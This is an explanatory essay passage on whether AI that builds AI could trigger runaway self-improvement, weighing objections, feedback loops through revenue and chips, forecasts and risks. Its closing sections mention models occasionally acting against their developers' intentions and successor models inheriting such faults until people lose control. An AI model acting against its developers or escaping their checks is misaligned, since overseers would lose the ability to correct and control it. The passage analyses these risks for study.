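François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a civilisation's accumulated tools and knowledge as well as a brain, so a better brain by itself achieves little. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it seems to advance at a steady pace despite exponential growth in the number of scientists and their funding.

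Yudkowsky replied that fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee brains had enormous consequences. Language models also weaken Chollet's first point, because they absorb much of human culture in training and work with human tools from the start. His point still holds for the need to run experiments. Chollet's comparison with science omits the most important link in the growth model, which is that better AI software would directly increase the supply of AI researchers. A discovery in physics does not create more physicists, because the number of scientists depends on population and budgets.

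The philosopher David Thorstad raises several objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), including bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. On the last point, economists have found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is compatible with runaway improvement. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson estimate an r of 5 to 7 for the price of computing power. Ideas can become much harder to find and still be worth the effort, as long as each one is valuable enough. Chip improvement did not run away because better chips did not produce more chip designers.

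Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess. Whether gains look steady depends partly on the scale, since every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in odds. Nobody knows which scale is right for research ability. His demand for strong evidence seems fair when the claim is that growth will accelerate until machines are as far above us as we are above mice, but a claim that a few years of progress could fit into one needs much less evidence.

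Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI has become central to building AI but expects friction to offset the gains. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. He doubts that a company could use thousands of similar agents well, because they tend to come up with the same ideas and someone has to find them useful work. He also expects people to keep competing for chips.

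The tests of independent research support the point about single scores. The point about similar agents implies a low λ, which could by itself push r below 1. Eth and Davidson instead expect copies of an AI to coordinate better than people because the copies can share what they know directly. By August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing useful work at a time, which suggests that Lambert set the practical limit too low. However, nobody outside the company knows how much the last 10,000 agents contributed.

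Lambert expected progress to look closer to linear than exponential. If the pace doubled once and then levelled off, that would still fit his view. An earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, predicted that AI would not become intelligent enough to transform the nature of whole fields. That prediction is hard to defend for mathematics after the autumn of 2026.

### How a general system could widen its own bottlenecks

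AlphaGo Zero learned only to play Go, so nothing it learned could help raise the limits set by its network and hardware. A general system might be able to work on its own limits. It could help design chips, plan experiments that need less compute, generate training data, or earn money for its developer to spend on all of these.

AI revenue already helps pay for data centres, although investors still provide much of the money. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues show that feedback loops through revenue, chips and data add to the software loop. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1, so it would fade by itself. If the other loops contribute another 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

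These loops are much slower. A better algorithm can be in use the same day, but a chip factory or a power station takes years to build, and other people can stop it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A runaway that depended on construction might still transform the world, but it would take years, and there would be visible signs such as building sites and power lines.

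A general system also has bottlenecks that a Go program does not, above all the need for an evaluator that improves with the system. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term. AI could keep improving at the coding and optimisation that speed up its own training, while its skill in medicine or management improved at an ordinary pace for lack of good data. The software loop would still work, but it would have little effect on most of the economy.

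### What forecasters expect

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might come, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were.

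At about the same time, METR ran a small forecasting study on the chance of a threefold acceleration, by 2029, in the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028, but a system could do that without causing a threefold acceleration.

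The recent record suggests that such forecasts have been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that in July. This is only a limited reason to distrust the superforecasters' 8%, because the predictions Todd scored concerned revenue and test scores, which can rise quickly for years without a feedback loop in AI research.

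### Risks of fast improvement

Rapid improvement is dangerous mainly because safety measures and institutions can't keep up. Eth and Davidson warn that safety measures adequate for one model could fail for another a few months later. Many proposed rules identify dangerous models by computing power, so they would miss one that became dangerous through better software on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that courts, regulators and labour markets adapt slowly, and that a small technical lead could grow into a very large gap in power between companies or countries.

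Most of this can happen without a runaway. In the example with r = 0.7, where progress slows from the start, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, and a company that reached that point six months before its rivals would have a large advantage for a while. An acceleration confined to checkable tasks could also be dangerous, because finding flaws in software is one of them. In its first weeks, Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, faster than people could repair them. Mass surveillance and personalised manipulation require only wider use of existing AI.

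Recursion poses another danger, whether it takes ten months or ten years. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic warns that if models build their successors, the successors could inherit these faults, which could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. A slower process would give people more chances to notice, provided they kept checking the models with methods the models had not designed.

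A true runaway would take away the time to respond. Anthropic would like the world to be able to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and says it would expect to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and prove to one another that they had. Comparable arrangements for nuclear missiles took decades to build, and training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.
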